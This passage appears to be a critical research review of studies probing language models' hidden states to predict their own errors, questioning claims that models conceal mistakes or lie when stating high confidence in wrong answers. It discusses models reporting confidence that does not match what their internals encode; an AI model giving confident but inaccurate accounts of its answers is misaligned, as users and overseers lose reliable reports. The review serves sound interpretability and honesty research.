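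A solution that stops before its answer line presumably counts as wrong. Its last token falls in the middle of a calculation, whereas a finished solution ends in the answer. A probe on the last token could separate unfinished solutions from finished ones almost perfectly, even if the hidden states carried no information about the quality of the reasoning. The stated ratings would also be less reliable, because an unfinished solution has no answer for the model to rate.

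Some of the results fit this suspicion. All five models with a cross-validated AUROC above 0.9 solved 53% of the problems or fewer, while Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, which solved more than 60%, scored 0.669 and 0.762. The probe also needed very few examples, reaching 0.917 on Qwen2.5-3B with 10 training problems. A probe with about 2,000 weights rarely learns that fast unless the two groups differ in a large and obvious way. But Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model don't fit the pattern, and Yuan and colleagues have another explanation, that mid-sized models make fewer and less systematic errors. A count of the solutions without an answer would help a lot in deciding between the two explanations, but they don't give one.

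A second set of figures in the paper may be a clue. When Yuan and colleagues compared positions in the solution on Qwen2.5-3B, the probe on the last token scored 0.800, not 0.953. They used 89 solutions for this comparison and don't explain how they chose them. Sampling noise is unlikely to account for the whole difference, since the 95% interval they give for another variant that scored 0.800 only reaches 0.883. If they kept only solutions with a full set of numbered steps, they would have excluded the unfinished ones, which would probably have lowered the score.

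Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, avoided this problem by allowing up to 12,000 tokens and keeping only outputs with a valid final answer. On competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a small probe on the final answer token had an AUROC of 0.86. Their own detector, Gnosis, reached 0.95. It is a network of about 5 million weights that uses the hidden states and attention patterns across the whole output. So even if the 0.953 figure is wrong, hidden states carry a strong signal of a model's mistakes in mathematics.

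### Whether the text hides the error

Yuan and colleagues go further and claim that the model conceals its errors. Their evidence comes from the first step of each solution, where a probe on the hidden state at the end of the step scored 0.787 on Qwen2.5-3B and a classifier that saw only the step's text scored 0.590. They call the 0.197 difference the "concealment gap" and say the signal is present before any error appears in the text.

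But the text classifier does little more than count words. It weights each word by how often it occurs in the step and how rare it is elsewhere, then fits a logistic regression to those weights. It could learn that solutions about triangles tend to go wrong, but it can't check a multiplication, so its failure is very weak evidence of what a competent reader would find.

In Yuan and colleagues' example of a hidden error, a farmer collects 260 litres of milk a day, and the model calculates the weekly total by multiplying by 30 instead of 7. The probe's error score is 0.932, but the model's stated confidence is 5 out of 5. The stated confidence is clearly wrong, but the error is visible in the written solution. Yuan and colleagues also don't report checking where the first mistake occurs in each solution, so some of the first steps may already have contained it.

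Language models that grade the text predict errors much better than classifiers built on simple text features. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the strongest baseline without hidden states is a classifier built on eleven such features, including how often the model verifies or backtracks and how long its sentences are. Ghasemabadi and Niu compared their detector, Gnosis, with language models that grade the text. On Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.90 for a reward model (a network trained to score answers) with 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed Gnosis on the same model's answers, 0.90 to 0.87, but Gnosis was ahead on a 4B model's answers, 0.89 to 0.84. Gemini also brings its own knowledge to the task, so its scores don't measure only what the text reveals. Still,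 the gap between Gnosis and a capable grader is closer to 0.05 than 0.20, and sometimes the grader does better.

The figures for the first step also have statistical problems. The 0.787 comes from the 89 solutions and has a 95% interval from 0.634 to 0.840, while Yuan and colleagues give a sample of 200 for the comparison with text. They also say that the first step achieves 98% of the full solution's performance, but this is true only against the lower figure of 0.800, and against 0.953 it achieves 83%.

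### Errors and difficult questions

By the end of the first step, the network has processed both the question and the step, but the text classifier isn't given the question. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that a problem is hard. That would help in deciding which answers to check, but it would not show whether the model had detected a mistake in its reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues tested for this by sampling five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both kinds. On Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.278 for right solutions and 0.481 for wrong ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, a difference of $d$ standard deviations translates into AUROC as

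$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d$ of 0.55 gives about 0.65. That is a rough conversion, but it suggests that much of the probe's original success came from telling hard problems from easy ones.

The control gave similar results for Qwen2.5-7B ($d = 0.63$) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.69). The difference was only 0.13 for the 14B model and −0.30 for the DeepSeek model, where correct solutions had higher error scores than incorrect ones. With 14 problems, the DeepSeek result could easily be chance. Yuan and colleagues report a range of 0.55 to 0.83 in their text, but this leaves out the 14B result, and 0.83 does not appear in their table.

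*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that run text through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty. Yet they still separated right and wrong answers to the same question. So there does seem to be some information about the particular attempt, on top of a larger amount about the question. (Difficulty isn't the only thing a probe could pick up instead of error, and other researchers have designed controls for the alternatives.)

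### The gap on other tasks

Yuan and colleagues' probe outperformed stated confidence by 0.28 in AUROC, which is at the high end of reported differences. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports gains of 0.09 to 0.15 for linear probes on factual recall and logical reasoning, and calibration error fell by nearly half.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gap in discrimination between a probe and a forecasting model's stated probabilities. The 8-billion-parameter model, which Eternis trained to predict news events, reads retrieved articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability. On 3,020 forecasts, the AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probability. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. When the model stated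 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

Recalibrating the stated probability on a sample of marked forecasts could fix much of this without access to the model's internals. The probe was fitted to marked examples, while the stated probability was left uncorrected, so comparing their ECE figures is not entirely fair. Sarfati and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a separate mathematics test, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. After correction, the model's stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe was still better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

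Results for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, were more like those in mathematics. On the forecasting questions, their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.669 and 0.691, respectively, compared with 0.768 and 0.783 for probes. But models often draft an answer or a probability in their reasoning, which a probe can detect. After Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the probe's AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence by 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and by 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the interval for GLM-4.7-Flash included zero.

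The forecasting probe may also be picking up question difficulty. Probes on the Eternis model already reached about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had started reasoning. The model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles contained the answer and on 26% to 33% when they didn't. A probe could therefore predict many of the model's mistakes by detecting whether the answer was in the prompt, which is a good basis for confidence but has nothing to do with flaws in reasoning.

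The contrast seems starkest for image questions. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, showed two small models photographs of food, with four answer options for each, in 19 conditions that ranged from clean images to heavy blur and low light. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its internal signal, the average probability of the tokens in the answer, had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.99 in every condition where Ferdous could calculate one, except severe low light. This signal requires no probe or training, so the comparison with stated confidence is more even than in the other studies.

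Ferdous used only about 100 images per condition, and the model rarely failed. It was 99% accurate on clean images, so the AUROC of 0.92 rests on a single wrong answer, which happened to have a lower token probability than about 92% of the right ones. Resampling the same images can't show how the score would change with a different mistake, so the narrow interval around it (0.86 to 0.97) is misleading. A condition with strong glare is more informative because it produced 13 errors. In that condition, the internal signal scored 0.91 and stated confidence scored 0.69.

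Severe low light produced the most errors, about 78 in 100, and the internal signal had no advantage there. Its AUROC was 0.62, against 0.68 for stated confidence. Accuracy fell by 77 percentage points from the clean images, but the average token probability fell by only 0.057 and stated confidence by 0.029. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence figure in only one of five trial attempts, so its stated confidence couldn't be included in the comparison. Ferdous acknowledges that the prompt's worked examples may have encouraged Qwen2-VL's constant stated confidence of 0.90.

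### Reasoning models and transfer between tasks

Reasoning models often reach an answer, go back over it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied these intermediate answers in six open reasoning models. They split each reasoning text at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another model mark the answer in each part as right or wrong, and trained probes to predict that mark from the hidden state at the end of the part. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles.

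The probes were also fairly well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues claim an expected calibration error below 0.1 throughout, though their table includes values of 0.13 and 0.14. They didn't ask the models to state their confidence, so the study can't show that stated confidence leaves out anything the probes detect.

They found that the probe could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Accuracy was 79% at the end of a part and 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. These figures are less impressive than they look, because about 77% of that model's intermediate answers on the same problems were right, and always predicting "right" would score about as well. (The training gave extra weight to the rarer class, so the probe wasn't trying to maximise plain accuracy. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence.)

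Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, and suggest that long-reasoning training strengthens the signal. Yuan and colleagues' results don't support that as a general rule, since their probe did better on the ordinary Qwen2.5-3B than on the DeepSeek reasoning model.

Probes trained to detect a model's errors on one task mostly transfer poorly to other tasks, which suggests that models don't have a single internal signal meaning "this is wrong". In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on ten datasets covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and sentiment, and tested each probe on the other nine. Most scored above chance, but little of the transfer remained after the researchers subtracted the score of a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities. The remaining transfer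 was mainly between tasks that draw on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models encode several distinct, skill-specific signals of error.

Later studies also mostly found that probes work poorly on tasks they weren't trained on. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics probes scored 0.54 and 0.55 on multiple-choice science questions, which is close to guessing, and even probes trained on such questions scored only 0.54 and 0.69 on new ones. A probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on grade-school mathematics scored 0.56 on logic puzzles. Calibration transfers even less well. Their logic probe ranked answers to hard competition problems well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its ECE on those problems was 0.31. Using a probe to detect errors therefore requires examples from the same task, marked as correct or incorrect.

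### Attempts to use the signal

A probe that predicts errors might also help prevent them. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe on two Qwen2.5 models. Each row below gives accuracy in per cent. The baselines differ because the tests used different sets of problems.

| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: none / best setting / strongest setting | 53 / 56 / 47 | 60 / 64 / 64 |
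| Choosing among 12 solutions: random / probe / majority vote / perfect choice | 56 / 62 / 75 / 88 | 72 / 70 / 75 / 91 |
| Self-correction: none / always revise / revise only wrong answers | 60 / 57 / 61 | 70 / 67 / 71 |
| Patching: none / replace hidden state / blend half and half / subtract error direction | 65 / 35 / 0 / 65 | 33 / 33 / 7 / 47 |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", and compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. The results show that the signal is hard to exploit, but they are much weaker evidence that it has no causal role.

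Steering changes the hidden state while the model writes. With $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ as the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the formula is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}})\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component along the error direction. Higher values reverse it, and at the strongest setting, $\alpha = 8$, the reversed component is seven times as large as the original. The reversal happens whichever way the component pointed, so strong steering pushes some states toward error and others away from it. The simplified code in the paper also applies the probe's weights to the raw hidden state, although Yuan and colleagues fitted them to a rescaled version, so the direction removed isn't quite the one the probe uses. We can therefore learn little about the signal from a failure to improve accuracy under these conditions.

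Choosing among several solutions is a fairer test, and the probe's poor result is expected given the control for difficulty. All 12 candidates answer the same problem, so recognising hard problems doesn't help the probe choose between them. It has to rely on the weaker signal that separates attempts at the same problem.

Orgad and colleagues had more success with the same idea. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one, which improved accuracy on trivia, a test of gender bias in pronouns, and mathematics. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong. The gain was minimal where the model was already mostly right, so the overall gains were smaller. It isn't clear why the two studies differ, but Yuan and colleagues' failure evidently doesn't apply to probes in general.

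In the self-correction test, asking the model to revise only its wrong answers raised accuracy by one point. A perfect error signal would have selected those same answers, so no signal could have done better. The gain was small because the model was poor at revising its work.

Yuan and colleagues regard patching as the strongest test. It copies hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. This usually lowered accuracy, but a hidden state carries far more than an error signal, including what the text has covered so far, so inserting one from another solution mid-calculation is likely to cause damage even without an error signal. Strangely, a half-and-half blend did more damage than complete replacement.

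Subtracting only the error direction tests the claim more directly, and it raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. Yuan and colleagues still count patching as a failure. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two more correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether patching works.

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to end the reasoning as soon as it gave an intermediate answer a high enough probability of being correct. With a threshold of 0.85, R1-Distill-Llama-8B used about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MATH barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.2%. They infer that the model encodes whether its answers are correct but doesn't use this information efficiently. That is reasonable as a claim about efficiency, but it doesn't show that the model fails to use the information at all. A model may use it and still keep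 checking because its training rewarded long reasoning.

Sarfati and colleagues came closer to testing whether stated confidence depends on the error signal. They removed real news articles from the prompt or inserted misleading ones, then measured the change in the probe's score and in the stated probability. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases, so they are related, at least in this model. But changing an article affects everything the network computes afterwards, so it could have changed each of them separately. None of these studies edited the error signal and measured the effect on stated confidence. They show that hidden states can contain information about mistakes that is missing from the stated confidence, but not whether the model ever uses that information.

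## Control experiments on what the probes are reading

Researchers often treat a probe that predicts a model's mistakes as evidence that the model knows about them. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A probe can predict from the hidden state whether the model's answer is wrong.
2. So the hidden state encodes the fact that the answer is wrong.
3. So the model knows that its answer is wrong.
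4. So a model that states high confidence in a wrong answer is withholding something it knows.

The results on mathematics, trivia and forecasting support the opening premise, at least for tasks like those the probe was trained on. They don't by themselves show that the probe is reading the model's knowledge of its own errors. A probe could pick up something that tends to accompany errors, such as an obscure topic. The information might also be available to anyone who reads the question, in which case it would be odd to call it self-knowledge.

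Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, help test what a probe has learned. Researchers train a second probe of the same design on labels altered to preserve only a suspected shortcut. If it does as well as the first, the shortcut is enough to explain the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method on hidden states from different positions in a chain of thought. Success rates may differ between positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along a state is. One control therefore shuffles the labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled successes. Subtracting the control's AUROC from the real probe's gives the part of the score that position can't explain.

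The same method could test whether the probe from Yuan and colleagues was only detecting solutions that had been cut off at the length limit. This would mean shuffling the labels separately within the finished and unfinished solutions and checking how much of the 0.953 score remained.

### Errors that look like recalled facts

Hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has stored, and not whether the result is true, according to Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, an open database, and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Llama got 3,506 right. They divided the errors into two kinds:

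- In an associated hallucination, the model relies on a strong association with the subject, but the association gives the wrong answer. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace.
- In an unassociated hallucination, the model has no such association to rely on. Asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, it might produce "Portland".

(Their example of a true statement based on the Chicago association is that Obama studied there. In fact he taught there, so the association seems to mislead people too.)

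To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama made 1,406 associated errors, 16% of its total. The table shows the AUROC of several signals for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

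| Signal, Llama-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, without any access to the model. Much of the probes' success on these errors could therefore come from distinguishing famous subjects from obscure ones, rather than from recognising mistakes. Fame is still a sensible basis for confidence, since a model should be less sure about people who barely appear in its training data.

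Associated errors are also more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of completions for the most-viewed subjects and 1% for the least-viewed.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train Llama to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that produced such errors. But it refused only 28% of questions that produced associated errors, compared with 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for those questions only to 33%.

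Associated errors resemble correct answers inside the network partly because the researchers defined them as errors that depend on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does. They acknowledge this for attention and offer other interventions, such as corrupting the hidden states of the subject's name, as an independent check. But information about the subject reaches the answer largely through attention, so the check isn't very independent. An AUROC of 0.69 is also well above chance, so the hidden states do contain some information about associated errors. The experiment covered only short factual completions and didn't ask the models to state their confidence.

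### Errors that a model repeats every time

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when asked again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors where this doesn't happen. They sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, they called it a self-consistent error. They then tested error detectors on equal numbers of self-consistent and varying errors. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

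| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe (a small neural network) | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, so it cannot detect errors that are the same in every sample. Its score for detecting errors can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary, which makes them look less reliable than the errors.

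The probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the others, across four models and two datasets. Hidden states can thus contain information about errors that resampling would never reveal. But the lower AUROC on self-consistent errors suggests that probes usually succeed partly by detecting that the model is unsure which answer to give, and resampling can often reveal that too.

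This could become more important as models improve. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The errors that remain in a large model would then be harder to detect, on average, than those in the small models that most probe studies use.

Tan and colleagues improved detection of self-consistent errors by giving the question and answer to a second model and adding a probe on its hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, a probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from another family, scored 0.813 on the same answers, and one on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best mixture of the two probes gave no weight to the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

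The larger models may simply know more science. But the result for the 3-billion-parameter Llama is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model has special access to its own mistakes.

### Predicting one model's errors from another model's hidden states

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested directly for such special access. They recorded which questions a model got right and trained one probe to predict this from the model's own hidden states. They trained other probes to predict the same thing from the hidden states of different models that had read the same question. The "premium gap" is the advantage of the model's own probe:

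$$\text{premium gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{best outside}}$$

If the gap is zero, the model's hidden states contain no useful information about its success that an outside model's hidden states lack. The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. All the probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

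Over all questions, the gap was tiny, ranging from −0.012 to 0.021 on facts and from −0.025 to zero on mathematics. This result is inconclusive because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, 82% of grade-school problems (GSM1K) and 72% of competition problems (MATH). An outside model's information about its own success could therefore stand in for information about the target's. To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

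On those disputed questions, the model's own probe was ahead by 0.015 to 0.034 in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. Ashuach and colleagues found no consistent advantage for mathematics, where the gaps ranged from −0.060 to 0.012. The factual advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. This fits their explanation that the private information concerns whether this particular model has retrieved the fact, whereas a mathematics problem is about equally difficult for every model.

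The private information is real but very limited. Ashuach and colleagues report a factual gap of about 5% of the distance between the outside probe's score and a perfect score. The AUROC of the model's own probe on the disputed questions, calculated from their percentages and averaged over layers, was only about 0.50 to 0.57. Part of the gap may also come from the outside probe doing unusually badly, because anything it detects about the outside model's success is misleading on these questions.

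To measure how much of the signal comes from the topic, they also reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses X, Y, and Z", and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on factual questions and 76% on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" is a good sign that a problem is hard. On GSM1K the AUROC fell to about 0.49, because a phrase like "savings account" reveals very little about the calculation.

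The earlier study by Yuan and colleagues also used competition problems, so any model could probably have detected the difficulty that their probe seems to have picked up. A weaker signal remained when they compared attempts at the same problem, but even that may not be private to the model that wrote the solutions, since another model could detect a mistake in the text. To find out, they would have had to give the same solutions to a second model and probe its hidden states. The experiments by Ashuach and colleagues can't answer this either, because their probes had no access to a solution.

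Difficulty can't explain the near-perfect corruption detection in the planted-error experiment, because every corrupted problem has a clean version with the same question. Goel and colleagues say their probe detects the model's "operational state", meaning whether it is working from corrupted input. But the planted error is in the prompt, so a probe on a second model given the same prompt would presumably detect it just as well, even though the second model has no access to the first one's internal state.

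### Facts that models hold but do not output

The best evidence that models know more than they output comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question and a given way of scoring answers,

$$K = \frac{\text{right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs}}$$

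A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its hidden states gives a higher $K$ than any score computed from its output probabilities. The candidate answers are all to the same question, so a probe can't raise $K$ by detecting that a question is hard or its subject obscure. This avoids the main objections to the other probe studies.

They asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B's candidates received these scores:

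| Candidate | Output probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model has about a three-in-four chance of giving the wrong answer "BMW", but the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. "BMW" looks very much like an associated error, so the probe can detect at least some associated errors when we compare its scores for answers to the same question.

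The probe gave a higher average $K$ than the output-based scores for every model and question type. The relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Some of this advantage may come from training, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the output-based scores did not. The probe can't have learned the facts themselves, though, because Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test questions. The gap for Llama is small because P(True) did well, so a model may be able to recognise a right answer when asked about it even if it rarely produces that answer. Asking for a confidence score in words or numbers worked so badly in early tests that Gekhman and colleagues left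 it out.

It would be a mistake to infer from this that Gemma knows "BMW" is wrong when it gives that answer.

 

The probe ranks "Volvo Buses" first using a hidden state that exists only because the researchers showed the model that answer. The hidden state for "BMW" does exist when the model answers, and the probe scores it just 0.024. But the probe scores the right answer "Volvo" only 0.080, so a low score alone is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Gekhman and colleagues compare the gap to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Someone who can pick a name from a list but can't recall it unaided isn't hiding the name. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that classifying a single answer as wrong may reflect uncertainty rather than knowledge of the fact.

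### Whether a confident wrong report is a lie

Even if a hidden state does contain information that an answer is wrong, a confident report can conflict with it for several reasons. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the output probabilities of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old, with linear probes on the same models. They sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

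- Confabulation: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- Heterogeneity: the output and the probe each do better on different questions.

Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the models' outputs were right 50% to 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. The prompt may have failed to draw out what the models could do, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would change the result substantially. On SciQ, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time and its probe 88.6%, but a mixture of the two was right 90.5% of the time, so the output contained some information that the probe had missed.

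The probes' main advantage was better calibration, partly because they had been trained on the task. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output was more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on the third dataset. If a little training can make the output more accurate than the probe, the original gap is weak evidence that the model contained information its output left out.

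The same distinction helps with the claim by Yuan and colleagues that models conceal their errors. Their "unfaithful region" of confident solutions, which contains 65% of the wrong ones, starts at a probe error score of 0.5. But Liu and colleagues draw their boundaries at one-third and two-thirds, so a solution with an error score of 0.55 would count as confabulation, because the probe is unsure. The 65% mixes such cases with ones where the probe is nearly certain of an error, and Yuan and colleagues don't say how many there are of each. (The comparison is loose, since Liu and colleagues studied output probabilities and not stated confidence.)

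Lying normally means saying something one believes to be false in order to mislead someone. Liu and colleagues note that even their "deception" category doesn't prove that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another, though any model that did so would fall into it. The probe studies don't establish that a model believes its answer is false, because a probe can succeed by detecting difficulty, familiarity or an error in the prompt. They also provide no evidence that the model aims to mislead. Models state almost the same high confidence whether they are right or wrong, which looks more like a habit than a response to a particular error, although a model that habitually bluffed would behave the same way.

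It would be better evidence of lying if the error signal itself raised the stated confidence, or if a model stated lower confidence in the same answer when sounding sure brought no advantage. Without such evidence, we can fairly call these reports overconfident, but not lies.

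## Experiments that change the confidence scale and the way of asking

Models may state steadily high confidence partly because of how researchers ask for it. Goel and colleagues' planted-error experiment used only one format, a score out of 10, so it can't show whether another scale or wording would have produced more than two values. Other studies have varied the scale, the prompt, the answer the model rates and the reasoning it does first. Models' reports bunch together in almost every format, but they usually still carry some information about which answers are right.

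### Few values on a scale of 101

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K, and TruthfulQA (questions that test for common misconceptions). The table shows averages over the three datasets.

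| Model | Most common value | Share of reports | Accuracy at that value | Share of top three values | Values used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.79 |
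| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 | 0.74 |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 values on the 0 to 100 scale, and three values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. But the AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 suggests that the reports still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, unlike the two values in the planted-error experiment, which reportedly had the same error rate.

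For Gemini, however, the figures can't all be correct. It was right on 78% of all questions, so out of 1,000 answers, 780 would be right and 220 wrong. It would give a rating of 100 to 684 of them, including 540 right answers and 144 wrong ones. At best, the other 76 wrong answers all rank below every right answer. Adding half of the ties at 100 gives the highest possible score:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{76}{220} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{540}{780}\cdot\frac{144}{220} \approx 0.57$$

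That is far below the reported 0.79. Calculating the limit from the separate figures for each dataset raises it slightly, to about 0.62. The reported AUROC for Qwen3-30B, 0.74, is also above its limit of 0.64 to 0.69.

In the paper's tables, accuracy at the most common value also falls by exactly 4 points from MMLU to GSM8K and by exactly 4 more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA for all six models, which would be very unlikely in measured data. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets only 75% of the GSM8K problems right, whereas Xiong and colleagues measured 93.6% for GPT-4 in 2023. I would not rely on the exact numbers until someone has checked them against the models' outputs.

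Models' stated confidence does bunch at a few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and state its confidence as a percentage. It used only eight values, and more than half of its reports were 95%. Over four classification datasets, the five most common values made up 92% of Qwen3-32B's reports and 96% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AUROC was 0.66 for Qwen3-32B and 0.69 for Claude. So heavily bunched reports can be informative, though these were much less informative than the best scores in the table above.

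### Longer, shorter and stranger scales

To compare scales, Dai and Wang use meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory. They rescale every report to run from 0 to 1, set a threshold for "high confidence" (0.9 or 0.95), and calculate

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of right answers with high confidence, $F$ is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones get high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1.1. If the two shares are equal, it is zero. Dividing meta-d′ by a measure of performance on the task itself gives an efficiency ratio, which should be 1 when the ratings use all the information behind the answers.

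Dai and Wang repeated the test on five scales and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. The average efficiency was 0.70 on a scale of 0–5, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. Every model did best on 0–20 and worst on 0–5. They recommend 0–20 as an alternative to the usual 0–100.

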